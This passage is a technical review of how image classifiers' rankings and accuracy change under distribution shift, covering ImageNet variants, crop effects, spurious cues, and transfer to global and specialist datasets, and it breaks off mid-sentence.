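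The combined baseline is the right one for testing whether a training method makes a network generalise further beyond its data. But someone who needs a classifier for sketches or odd photographs has no reason to discount an advantage because it came from the training data. The combined baseline is also harder to use because it requires a labelled test set from every training source, and outsiders cannot make one for a private collection like the one used to train CLIP.

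Newer studies often control for clean accuracy more simply, or not at all. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add snow, fog, cartoon style and 11 other changes to pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, at gradually increasing strength. For each of more than 40 classifiers, it measured how much the error rose from unaltered to altered pictures and divided that by AlexNet's rise. Larger models had lower ratios, such as 0.58 for the largest version of the transformer DeiT3 and 0.75 for the smallest, but the paper attributes part of this improvement to higher clean accuracy.

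Other differences in their results are harder to explain that way. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, has higher clean accuracy than a DeiT3 of similar size but lost more under the changes (0.69 compared with 0.61). Nearly the same transformer trained with an older recipe scored 0.93, so how developers train a network can matter more than its design. Pre-training that transformer without labels on ImageNet's own pictures lowered its score to 0.64, while labelled pre-training on the much bigger ImageNet-21K lowered it only to 0.72. These results suggest that varied data is not the only way to gain robustness beyond clean accuracy, although Dünkel and colleagues did not fit a baseline and their pictures are artificial.

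*CLIMP* (2026) makes a stronger claim for model design. Its CLIP-style models use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and were trained on about 12 million captioned pictures. On ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A that its creators also selected with a ResNet-50, the better of two versions scored 49.8%. A transformer-based CLIP trained on 167 times as many pictures scored 42.3%. But these are raw accuracies on one adversarially selected test, where a model can score higher because its design differs from the ResNet-50's. Averaged over five shifted tests, the best Mamba version led the best transformer trained on the same data by only 2 points.

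## When does the ranking of models change?

If every model lay exactly on one rising line, clean and shifted tests would rank them in the same order, however steep the line. A model with lower clean accuracy scores higher on a shifted test only if its advantage in effective robustness exceeds the lead that the line predicts for its rival. This can happen when the two models have nearly equal clean accuracy, or when one of them lies far from the line.

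### Evidence for stable rankings

ImageNetV2 is the standard example of a shift that lowers every score and leaves the order almost intact. Recht and colleagues ranked more than 60 models on the original validation images and on their new ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Rank | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
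| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 23 | 66.1% | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 30 | 65.3% | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |

PNASNet and NASNet moved most, but they tie on the new images to the first decimal place, so their change of order means little.

Recht and colleagues also used the ranking to test a common worry that newer models led on ImageNet because researchers had tuned models against the same validation images for years. If so, the newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones on fresh images and dropped in the ranking. They lost slightly less. Over-tuning could still have lowered every model's score on the fresh images by the same number of points, but that would not change the ranking.

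The ranking also held when the researchers changed how they selected the images. They built three versions of ImageNetV2, choosing images by how often workers picked each one as an example of its class. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions, about as much as between the weakest and strongest of nearly all the convolutional networks tested that came after AlexNet. Clean accuracy still predicted the scores on all three versions well. Small decisions about which correctly labeled images to include can therefore shift accuracy as much as years of research, while hardly affecting which model scores higher.

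In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the dataset far more. They chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes and took 1,000 images for each from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned web pictures. A text-only language model selected the pictures whose captions best fitted the noun's definition, and nobody checked the labels. The images differ so much from ImageNet's that a network could tell which dataset a picture came from 97% of the time.

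Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, from scratch on ImageNot. They fixed the amount of tuning for each in advance so that they could not keep adjusting a network until it reached its expected rank. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in exactly the same order on both. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

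ImageNot shows that architectures that do better on one dataset also do better after retraining on another. It does not show that a trained model keeps its rank when the test images change, which is what ImageNetV2 tests. All nine architectures were also trained on the same images, which rules out differences in training data, one of the main causes of ranking reversals. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews this and similar evidence and adds that rankings are largely the same for top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy, although finer comparisons depend on the measure.

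### Differences smaller than the error

A test set is a sample of the pictures that could have been in it, so a score comes with a margin of error. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 88% accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the 95% margin of sampling error is $1.96\sqrt{0.88\times0.12/50{,}000}=0.0028$, or about 0.3 points either way. At the same accuracy on a test of 7,500 images, the size of ImageNet-A, it is about 0.7 points.

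The margin for the difference between two models is usually smaller than these figures suggest, because both models are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes. Only images that exactly one model classifies correctly affect the difference. If those images make up a share $d$ of the test and the models have nearly equal accuracy, this margin is about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$. The last column assumes $d=6\%$, an invented but plausible figure for two strong models.

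| Test size | Margin for one score of 88% | Margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (ImageNet validation) | 0.28 points | 0.21 points |
| 10,000 (ImageNetV2) | 0.64 points | 0.48 points |
| 7,500 (ImageNet-A) | 0.74 points | 0.55 points |

The leading models now score within half a point of each other on clean images. ViT-22B scores 89.5%, Perception Encoder 89.3%, SigLIP 2 89.1% and ViT-G 89.0%. On ObjectNet the gaps are much wider, and ViT-22B falls from first to third. Perception Encoder leads with 80.2%, followed by SigLIP 2 at 78.6%, ViT-22B at 74.3% and ViT-G at 69.6%.

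Training also adds chance to a model's score, because the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images are random. Training the same network twice therefore gives two different scores. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained image classifiers 100 times for each combination of network and dataset, changing only the random seed. A higher average accuracy did not mean more consistent results, and larger networks had fewer extreme runs but no smaller overall spread. The study's image datasets were all small, so the size of the spread may not carry over to ImageNet. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which the best model under one seed often lost under another.

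A larger test set does not reduce this second kind of error. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$ points and each method gets $k$ runs, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two methods' averages is about $1.96\,s\sqrt{2/k}$. With $s=0.2$, that is 0.55 points for one run per method and 0.25 points for five. This error matters to anyone who concludes from a single run that one *training method* is better than another, but someone choosing between two finished models can ignore it because those models will not change.

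### Different training data and methods

Many reversals are much too large to be chance. Some of the largest involve CLIP, whose varied training data put it far above the line. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, the largest CLIP model was slightly behind ResNet-50 on clean images, and it was also behind on the corrected ReaL labels, at 80.7% against 82.6%. But on ImageNet-R, it scored 87.7% and ResNet-50 scored 35.4%.

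Training on image alterations that resemble those in a test can also reverse the ranking of two models, even between two corruption benchmarks. The noise-based method ANT scored 0.4 points better than AugMix on ImageNet-C but 1.5 points worse on the unfamiliar corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar.

Yet the order can change a great deal when the network and the training pictures are the same and nobody has aimed at the test. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, compared twelve ResNet-50s that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, each by a different published method. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on top of each. Four of the twelve show the pattern:

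| Method | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% (1st) | 61.4% (1st) | 18.9% (7th) | 19.2% (8th) | 2.3% (3rd) |
| SwAV | 75.0% (2nd) | 61.3% (2nd) | 18.7% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) | 2.4% (2nd) |
| MoCo | 74.4% (3rd) | 61.1% (3rd) | 24.4% (1st) | 26.1% (1st) | 1.8% (4th) |
| OBoW | 72.8% (7th) | 59.8% (5th) | 18.9% (6th) | 19.7% (5th) | 3.3% (1st) |

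DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3, leads MoCo by 0.7 points on clean images but trails it by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Each of those two sets has at least 30,000 images, so sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the methods into four families by how they learn, but no family did consistently better than the others, and they could not explain the gaps. The ImageNet-A scores are less informative because all twelve networks have the same architecture as the reference model and score between 1.1% and 3.3%.

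A larger study of the same kind found more agreement. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, none of them using images from outside ImageNet. Rankings on most of the tests, including ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, were positively correlated. The main exceptions were computed adversarial attacks and a test of images repainted in other styles. Some of the models had trained on such repainted images, which probably gave them an advantage specific to that test.

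### Image size and cropping

At test time, a classifier normally receives a square cut from the middle of a photograph, often 224 pixels wide. Training uses random crops of varying size, so objects tend to appear at a different scale in training and testing. Two models can therefore score differently on a shifted test because one gets a larger or better-framed picture.

Djolonga and colleagues measured this by testing models at eight image sizes from 64 to 768 pixels. They also applied FixRes, a brief further training on ImageNet with the same kind of crop that the test uses, at a higher resolution. The effect depended on the test:

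- **ImageNet-A and ObjectNet:** choosing the best image size raised accuracy considerably for most models, and FixRes often raised it considerably further.
- **ImageNet and ImageNetV2:** FixRes brought only marginal gains on ImageNet, and the two changes often helped slightly on ImageNetV2.
- **ImageNet-C:** the best size was often the one used in training, and FixRes rarely changed that. The benchmark's images are already cropped to 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no detail.
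- **Video frames:** larger images helped small networks but not large ones.

Choosing the best image size this way uses the test labels, so the gains are an upper limit on what a developer could expect. But a developer can raise the image size for other reasons and gain on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet without noticing why. If a new model is tested at 512 pixels and an older one at 224, the difference in their scores may partly reflect image size rather than what the models have learned.

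In the zoom study by Taesiri and colleagues, enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping its centre, without changing the network, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. That is higher than the 9.6% that the transformer ViT-B/32 scores with the standard crop.

Six networks then classified many versions of each picture, cropped at different sizes and positions, and a picture counted as correct if the network recognised it in at least one version. The table shows results for five of the networks with the 36 most useful crops. Guessing 36 different classes at random for each picture would score 18% on ImageNet-A and about 32% on ObjectNet.

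| Model | ImageNet-A, standard crop | ImageNet-A, best of 36 | ObjectNet, standard crop | ObjectNet, best of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 31.4% | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| VGG-16 | 2.7% | 46.7% | 28.3% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 55.7% | 36.2% | 69.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.6% | 68.4% | 30.9% | 70.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 97.2% | 66.3% | 89.6% |

With the standard crop, ResNet-50 ranks last on ImageNet-A because the test consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. With the best crop, it moves ahead of AlexNet and VGG-16, as expected from its clean accuracy. On ObjectNet, using the best crop eliminates its 5-point lead over ViT-B/32. Best-crop scores are unrealistic because choosing the crop requires knowing the answer, but they show that the usual ranking partly reflects framing. CLIP stays far ahead with either crop, so framing does not explain its lead.

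Taesiri and colleagues trace much of the effect to where the objects are. In ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the useful part of the picture is usually at the centre. ResNet-50 scored about 25 points higher on ImageNet-A and 23 points higher on ObjectNet with the best central crops than with crops at the worst off-centre position, compared with 1 to 5 points on the other sets. ObjectNet's bias towards the centre may come from its long, narrow phone photographs. Zooming in on the centre helped all the networks trained on ImageNet but not CLIP, so tighter crops would shrink CLIP's lead.

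Published scores are not always based on the same image crop. Gavrikov and Keuper reran every model on one system with identical settings because they found that some researchers had prepared their test images inconsistently, which made the results impossible to compare.

### Cues that stop working

In the cases so far, clean accuracy failed to predict how some models rank on shifted data. It can also predict the reverse of the actual ranking. Suppose most pictures of cows in a dataset show grass. A model that relies on the grass scores well on similar pictures and badly on cows at the beach. A model that ignores the grass scores slightly lower on the similar pictures but higher on the beach pictures. Among models that differ mainly in how much they use the background, higher clean accuracy would then mean lower shifted accuracy.

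Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report that such reversals occur in several real datasets, not only in theory. ("ID", or in-distribution, data resemble the training data.) They also point out that a common way of selecting models can hide these reversals. Researchers often train many versions of a model, keep the one with the best clean accuracy and test only that one under the shift. When versions with higher clean accuracy do worse under the shift, this practice discards the most robust versions untested, and the published results make clean accuracy look like a better guide to robustness than it is.

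Sanyal and colleagues deliberately created the reversal to find out what conditions it requires. In one experiment, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks to recognise land use in satellite pictures. They arranged the training data so that the region of the world was a clue to the correct label, and gave pictures a wrong label with a probability of 0.5. The shifted test lacked this link between region and label.

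| Training labels | Networks trained until they fit every label? | Clean and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half subject to noise | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| No added noise | Yes | Rise together |
| Half subject to noise | No (for example, stopped early) | Rise together, less closely |

The misleading cue was not enough by itself, and further tests indicated that the wrong labels alone were not enough either. A network cannot reproduce wrong labels from the object in the picture, so it memorises them using details unrelated to the class. Relying on these details does little harm on similar pictures but a lot when the shift changes them.

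Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier that adds up weighted features and looks at the sign of the total. Suppose that it puts a weight between $\tau$ and $M$, in size, on each of $k$ irrelevant features. The shift moves these features by random amounts with spread $\sigma$, and on average it pushes the total in the wrong direction by at least $\tau\gamma k$, where $\gamma$ measures how directly the shift opposes the weights. If no picture started with a total above $C$, and $C$ is less than $\tau\gamma k$, the probability that a picture on the positive side ends up on the wrong side is at least

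$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, the formula guarantees an error rate of 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. This is why more data can reduce shifted accuracy. In the paper's simulations, larger datasets with the same rate of wrong labels contained more wrong labels in total, so the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them. Shifted accuracy fell while clean accuracy rose.

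Neither study shows that this happens on the usual ImageNet tests. Sanyal and colleagues used far more wrong labels than relabelling studies have found in ImageNet's validation set, and they built the misleading cue themselves. For ordinary ImageNet models, clean accuracy and accuracy on the main natural test sets rise together.

But most of those tests would not reveal a misleading cue, because a test can do so only if the cue stops working in the test pictures. ImageNet-C corrupts photographs but leaves their backgrounds in place, and ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced the original images, along with its biases. ObjectNet is a better test for this purpose because its backgrounds are chosen randomly.

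*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example using datasets of coloured digits. In most of them, colour points to the right answer, but in one it points to the wrong answer 90% of the time. Ordinary methods did well on most of the datasets and poorly on the reversed one. Adding training data in which colour was a good guide left a large gap between typical and worst results, while adding data in which colour pointed the wrong way made the gap much smaller. A method that would fail without such reversed examples can therefore look robust on a benchmark that includes them in its training data.

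### The kind and strength of the shift

Some models degrade slowly and others abruptly, so the better model under a light shift can be the worse one under a heavy shift. CNS-Bench, which Dünkel and colleagues built with an image generator, can show such reversals because it applies each of its 14 changes at gradually increasing strength. For each change, they trained a small add-on to the generator and increased the strength by turning up the add-on's influence. They switched the add-on off during the early stages of generation, which fix the layout, so the object roughly keeps its shape while the style or weather changes. An automatic filter removed images in which the object was no longer recognisable, leaving about 192,000.

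When images were given a weak painting style, the plain vision transformer ViT lost the least accuracy of the architectures compared, but it did worse than others when the style was strong. This change in order is not just noise, because Dünkel and colleagues counted models as tied when their margins of error overlapped. With a cartoon style, the order was the same at every strength.

They also recorded how strong each effect was when a model first misclassified a picture. Snow caused failures gradually, as it covered more of the object. Cartoon style caused many failures at about the same moderate strength, possibly because ImageNet has a "comic book" class and models began to choose it. With painting style, the transformer DeiT3 failed on more pictures gradually as the strength increased, while the convolutional network ConvNeXt had a sharp rise in failures at one strength.

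These rankings compare *losses* of accuracy, so a model can rank higher because its clean accuracy was lower. ConvNeXt has higher clean accuracy than DeiT3, so it can remain more accurate up to some corruption strength even as it loses more. mCE averages over five strengths, which hides any strength at which one model overtakes the other. A buyer whose cameras will operate in light snow needs a different figure from one whose cameras will operate in blizzards.

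The choice of average can also change which model ranks first. Ozbulak and colleagues averaged the scores of twelve networks on five test sets in two ways. When they weighted the average by the number of images, MoCo came first and OBoW seventh. When they used the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, OBoW came first. OBoW scored 3.3% on ImageNet-A and MoCo scored 1.8%. That difference enters the geometric mean as an 83% improvement, although it is 1.5 points on a test where both networks fail almost completely.

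### How a high correlation can hide an unsettled order at the top

Studies of ranking often report one correlation over all their models. That number depends on how widely the models are spread as well as on how well clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Suppose that shifted accuracy follows a line with a slope of 1, and that individual models scatter around it with a standard deviation of $e$ points. If the models' clean accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ points, the correlation is

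$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

Two models whose clean accuracies differ by $D$ points keep their order under the shift with probability $\Phi\big(D/(e\sqrt2)\big)$, where $e$ is the scatter in points. The table uses $e=2$.

| Spread of clean accuracy ($s$) | Correlation | Chance that two models $s$ points apart keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (AlexNet to the best models) | 0.98 | over 99% |
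| 2 points | 0.71 | 76% |
| 0.5 points (leading models only) | 0.24 | 57% |

Clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy with the same precision in every row. The correlation is nearly perfect in a group that runs from AlexNet to the newest networks, because almost any test separates very weak models from very strong ones. Among the leading models, however, the clean ranking predicts the shifted ranking little better than chance, and most people who consult a benchmark care about comparing those models.

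The accuracies that Ozbulak and colleagues list for the twelve self-supervised networks show this. The correlation between clean accuracy and ImageNet-R accuracy, calculated from that list, is 0.67 across all twelve networks but 0.01 across the seven best, whose clean accuracies lie between 72.8% and 75.1%. For ImageNet-Sketch, the correlation falls from 0.64 to −0.05. For ImageNetV2, it stays at 0.97 for the seven best, because models scatter so little around the line on that test. Seven networks are too few for precise figures, but the difference between the tests is large.

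The relation between scores also weakens on clean images. Among the stronger models Beyer and colleagues tested, accuracy on the original ImageNet labels tracked accuracy on the corrected labels less closely. They took this as a sign that both scores were nearing the end of their usefulness.

ImageNot's correlation of 0.99 likewise comes from architectures that span 28 points of clean accuracy. The architectures rank in exactly the same order on ImageNot and ImageNet, which is more impressive than the correlation. But when Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped and otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2, the leader on unaltered images, on both datasets.

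## Do the gains carry over to other photographs and tasks?

The shifted tests discussed so far use ImageNet's classes, and most of their pictures come from the web. Gains on them would matter more if they also appeared on photographs from ordinary homes, clinics or forests. To check for such gains, some researchers test finished models on new photographs without further training. Others train the models further on a new task and measure how well they learn it, an approach called transfer learning.

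### Household objects around the world

Pictures scraped from the web come mostly from Europe and North America. To counter this, *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) collected 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object from six world regions. DollarStreet, a similar collection, has about 38,000 pictures of 96 classes, such as stoves, beds and everyday shoes, from homes in 54 countries.

In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) tested 98 models on both collections. The models ranged from small ImageNet-trained networks to DINOv2 and versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion pictures. For each test, they fitted a straight line to the models' accuracies on plain percentage axes. The line's slope is the number of percentage points gained on that test for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

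| Test | Overall gain in points | Slope | Share of variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 37.7 | 1.18 | 99% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 63.0 | 1.37 | 75% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.4 | 1.50 | 74% |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 | 90% |
| GeoDE | 33.5 | – | – |
| DollarStreet | 18.9 | 0.53 | 93% |

The slopes for Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet average 1.44, which is 2.7 times the DollarStreet slope of 0.53. Richards and colleagues round this ratio to 2.5 in their summary and also apply it to ImageNet itself, but the DollarStreet slope means ImageNet accuracy rose only 1.9 times as fast as DollarStreet accuracy. They list no slope for GeoDE, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C.

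If these slopes reflect what the models can do, the fast progress on Sketch and ImageNet-R is a poor guide to progress on ordinary household photographs. But a low slope can also come from the percentage scale or from labels that don't fit the pictures.

### Would another scale change the result?

DollarStreet's percentage slope could be low just because models start with very low scores there. A probit slope near 1 would suggest that models improved about as much on DollarStreet as on ImageNet, while one well below 1 would suggest that something besides low starting scores limited their gains.

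Richards and colleagues fitted their lines only on the percentage scale, but the range of possible answers is easy to calculate. Take an improvement from 60% to 80% on ImageNet. With a slope of 0.53, DollarStreet accuracy rises by 10.6 points, and the probit slope depends on where it started:

| DollarStreet accuracy before | After | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.6% | 1.08 |
| 10% | 20.6% | 0.78 |
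| 20% | 30.6% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 50.6% | 0.46 |

The paper gives a DollarStreet accuracy of 23.5% for one ImageNet-trained vision transformer. Weaker networks presumably started lower, perhaps near 10%, so a probit slope of roughly 0.8 is a reasonable guess. For ObjectNet, a starting accuracy of 18% and the measured slope of 1.46 give a probit slope of about 1.4. Using the probit scale therefore narrows the difference between the two tests' slopes but probably does not remove it.

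How the photographer framed the object also affects a test's starting score. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 ObjectNet pictures. Six networks scored 20 to 30 points higher on the boxed objects than on the whole pictures. A change that large can alter a percentage slope considerably even when the models stay the same.

A later experiment allows a direct comparison on both scales. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained versions of SigLIP on 1, 10 and 100 billion captioned web pictures. Every version processed 100 billion examples in total, so training repeated the smaller datasets many times. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for their largest network.

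| Test | 1 billion pictures | 100 billion pictures | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Probit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 75.1% | 4.7 | 16% | 0.14 |
| DollarStreet | 50.0% | 52.6% | 2.6 | 5% | 0.07 |
| GeoDE | 94.0% | 95.2% | 1.2 | 20% | 0.11 |

Accuracy rose by the fewest points on GeoDE, but errors there fell by the largest proportion. GeoDE's slope against ImageNet is 0.26 on the percentage scale and 0.77 on the probit scale. DollarStreet's slopes are 0.55 and 0.46, so progress there looks slow on either scale. This comparison covers one network size and rather small gains, so it serves more as a check on the larger study than as a replacement for it.

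### Labels that do not fit

DollarStreet's low slope may have more to do with its labels. An ImageNet-trained model can output only ImageNet's class names, so Richards and colleagues used a published list that pairs each DollarStreet class with one of them. Some pairs fit well, such as "refrigerator" with "refrigerator", but others hardly fit. Ceilings are paired with "tile roof", toys with "toyshop", and medication with "medicine cabinet".

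Labels that don't fit their pictures shrink every measured gain in proportion to the share of pictures affected, as wrong labels do. If half the DollarStreet pictures had no fitting label and models always failed on them, a real slope of 1.06 would appear as 0.53. The actual share of DollarStreet pictures without a fitting label is unknown.

GeoDE's labels are easier to match. A GeoDE class can correspond to many ImageNet classes, so a prediction of any of about 20 breeds counts as "dog", and the researchers left out four classes that had no good match. The vision transformer that scored 23.5% on DollarStreet scored 65.4% on the GeoDE classes that overlap with DollarStreet's. The 18 zero-shot models in the study predicted each dataset's own class names instead of ImageNet's, so the fitted lines combine two versions of the task.

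Richards and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of the vision transformer on DollarStreet's training pictures. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%. The rest of the network had not changed, so it must already have extracted most of the information needed to tell the objects apart. With only 5% of the training pictures, accuracy still reached 52.8%. This suggests that much of the original failure came from the labels.

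Some of the improvement could instead have come from the retrained layer learning what stoves and beds look like in homes that ImageNet rarely shows. Either explanation could account for the rise in GeoDE accuracy from 65.4% to 77.0% after the same retraining. Researchers could separate the two by retraining the last layer on DollarStreet's classes using only pictures from Europe, then testing it on the other regions.

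### The gap between Europe and Africa

The labelling problem affects comparisons between regions less, because pictures from every region use the same class list. Richards and colleagues measured accuracy on DollarStreet and found that all models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on those from Africa. The gap was 5.4 points at the low end of ImageNet accuracy and 19.1 points at the high end. As models improved, accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones.

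Most of that widening happened among weak models. ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the size of the gap.

Measuring in percentage points could also have widened the gap on DollarStreet. A gap of 19.1 points is at least 0.48 probit units, whatever the two accuracies. A gap of 5.4 points is also 0.48 units if the weakest model scored about 8.7% in Europe and 3.3% in Africa, so the relative disadvantage of African pictures might not have changed. But if that model scored 25% and 19.6%, its gap was only 0.18 units, and the disadvantage did grow. Comparing regional accuracies on a probit scale would show whether it grew.

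Household income explains only part of the gap. When Richards and colleagues compared European and African homes with similar incomes, one CLIP model still scored 6.6 points higher on the European pictures in one income band and 8.7 points higher in another.

Methods that help on corrupted images did little to narrow this gap. Of the five methods, only AugMix narrowed it on both collections, by 0.9 points on DollarStreet and 1.9 on GeoDE compared with an ordinary ResNet-50. Each of the other four narrowed the gap on one collection and widened it on the other. Larger models and larger datasets did not narrow the gap, though the error bars were wide.

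The choice of training pictures seems to matter more. Retraining the vision transformer's last layer on DollarStreet cut its regional gap on that dataset from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Its gap on GeoDE fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points in the main experiment, but a similar run in the appendix left it at 4.3, so the GeoDE improvement is uncertain. DINOv2, whose developers selected its training pictures carefully, had the smallest GeoDE gap of all 98 models, at 2.5 points.

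*No Filter* (2024) shows more clearly how a choice of training data can raise one score and lower another. Developers often filter web pictures to keep only those with English captions. Models trained without that filter did worse on ImageNet but significantly better on DollarStreet and GeoDE. A developer choosing data by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have kept the filter.

More unfiltered data can also help after ImageNet accuracy has nearly stopped rising. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, going from 10 to 100 billion pictures added 0.7 points on ImageNet, 1.2 on DollarStreet, and only 0.1 on GeoDE, where accuracy was already above 95%.

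### Datasets collected for practical use

All these tests except the retraining experiment use a finished model without further training. But someone who wants to identify crop diseases usually has labelled examples and trains the model further on them. The case for using ImageNet accuracy to predict how well models do in such uses rested largely on Kornblith and colleagues' finding that it correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on 12 other datasets.

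Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 of those datasets consisted of pictures from the web. They therefore chose six datasets that specialists had collected for a particular use, four of them from competitions on Kaggle, a site where organisations offer prizes for the best models. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and tuned the training settings for each.

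Across the full range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks. This relationship was different among networks above 70% ImageNet accuracy. The table gives their slopes, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 | 0.17 |
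| SIIM-ISIC | Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava | Identifying leaf diseases | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS | Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Scores can stay flat as ImageNet accuracy rises because a task is too easy. That probably explains EuroSAT, where every network above 60% ImageNet accuracy scored over 98.5%. The eye-disease task still had room for improvement, since the winning entry scored 0.936 on the competition's agreement measure, where 1 is perfect. Yet better ImageNet networks did not score higher. With larger images, more augmentation and extra training data, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896, while the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890 with the same changes.

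The 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared had an even narrower range of ImageNet accuracies, from 71.6% to 80.8%, and still showed a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning, although low correlations are also to be expected when networks have similar ImageNet accuracy. Part of the difference between the studies comes from averaging, because the 0.96 relates ImageNet accuracy to the average over all 12 tasks, which evens out chance differences on single tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also ruled out some other explanations. Their own set-up produced the usual strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so a small number of classes cannot be the reason. The training sets were of similar size in both studies, and the number of parameters did not predict success on the practical tasks either.

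They suggest that whether the gains carry over depends on where the pictures come from. A model that learns from enough web pictures will do well on most datasets made from web pictures, but the web contains few retinal scans or microscope slides. This explanation fits most of their results, but not all. Cassava leaves look more like ImageNet photographs than the stained cells in the protein task do, yet ImageNet accuracy predicted success better on the protein task than on the cassava task.

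For every practical dataset except EuroSAT, a network's average score on the other five helped predict its score on that one, even after the researchers accounted for its ImageNet accuracy. A benchmark built from such tasks could therefore measure something useful that ImageNet does not.

Gains on a corruption benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. In a separate experiment on the camera-trap and eye-disease data, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt started from ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different augmentations. AugMix, which greatly improves results on ImageNet-C, raised ImageNet accuracy but did not help on the two new tasks. RandAugment, which also alters training images at random, helped on both ImageNet and the new tasks. CLIP's large ViT-L/14 version beat all 19 networks on four of the six datasets, but when the researchers compared the same architectures with and without CLIP's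 training data, the data clearly helped on only three.

Even on web pictures, the link between ImageNet accuracy and transfer depends on how developers train the network. Kornblith and colleagues retrained all their networks with the same settings. When they instead used publicly available versions with the learned features fixed, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a few training choices, such as label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming fully confident in any class. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but their effect on transfer was about as large as the difference between the best and worst networks in the study.

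### Wildlife, plants and microscope images

The newest large comparison, *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), tested 46 vision models on nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images. The tasks include recognising individual beluga whales, identifying plants from dried specimens and naming animal behaviours in drone video. Stevens left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its features. Most scores are averaged over classes, so rare species count as much as common ones.

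ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average BioBench scores (95% confidence interval 20% to 58%). The rank correlation was 0.55 for all the models and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet, although one passage in the paper gives the drop as 0.82 to 0.55. From the 0.42, Stevens calculates that choosing between two strong models by ImageNet accuracy would pick the worse one about 30% of the time, but the formula used is for a different kind of rank correlation. For normally distributed scores, the figure would be closer to 36%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

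The best model from each family shows where some of the disagreement comes from:

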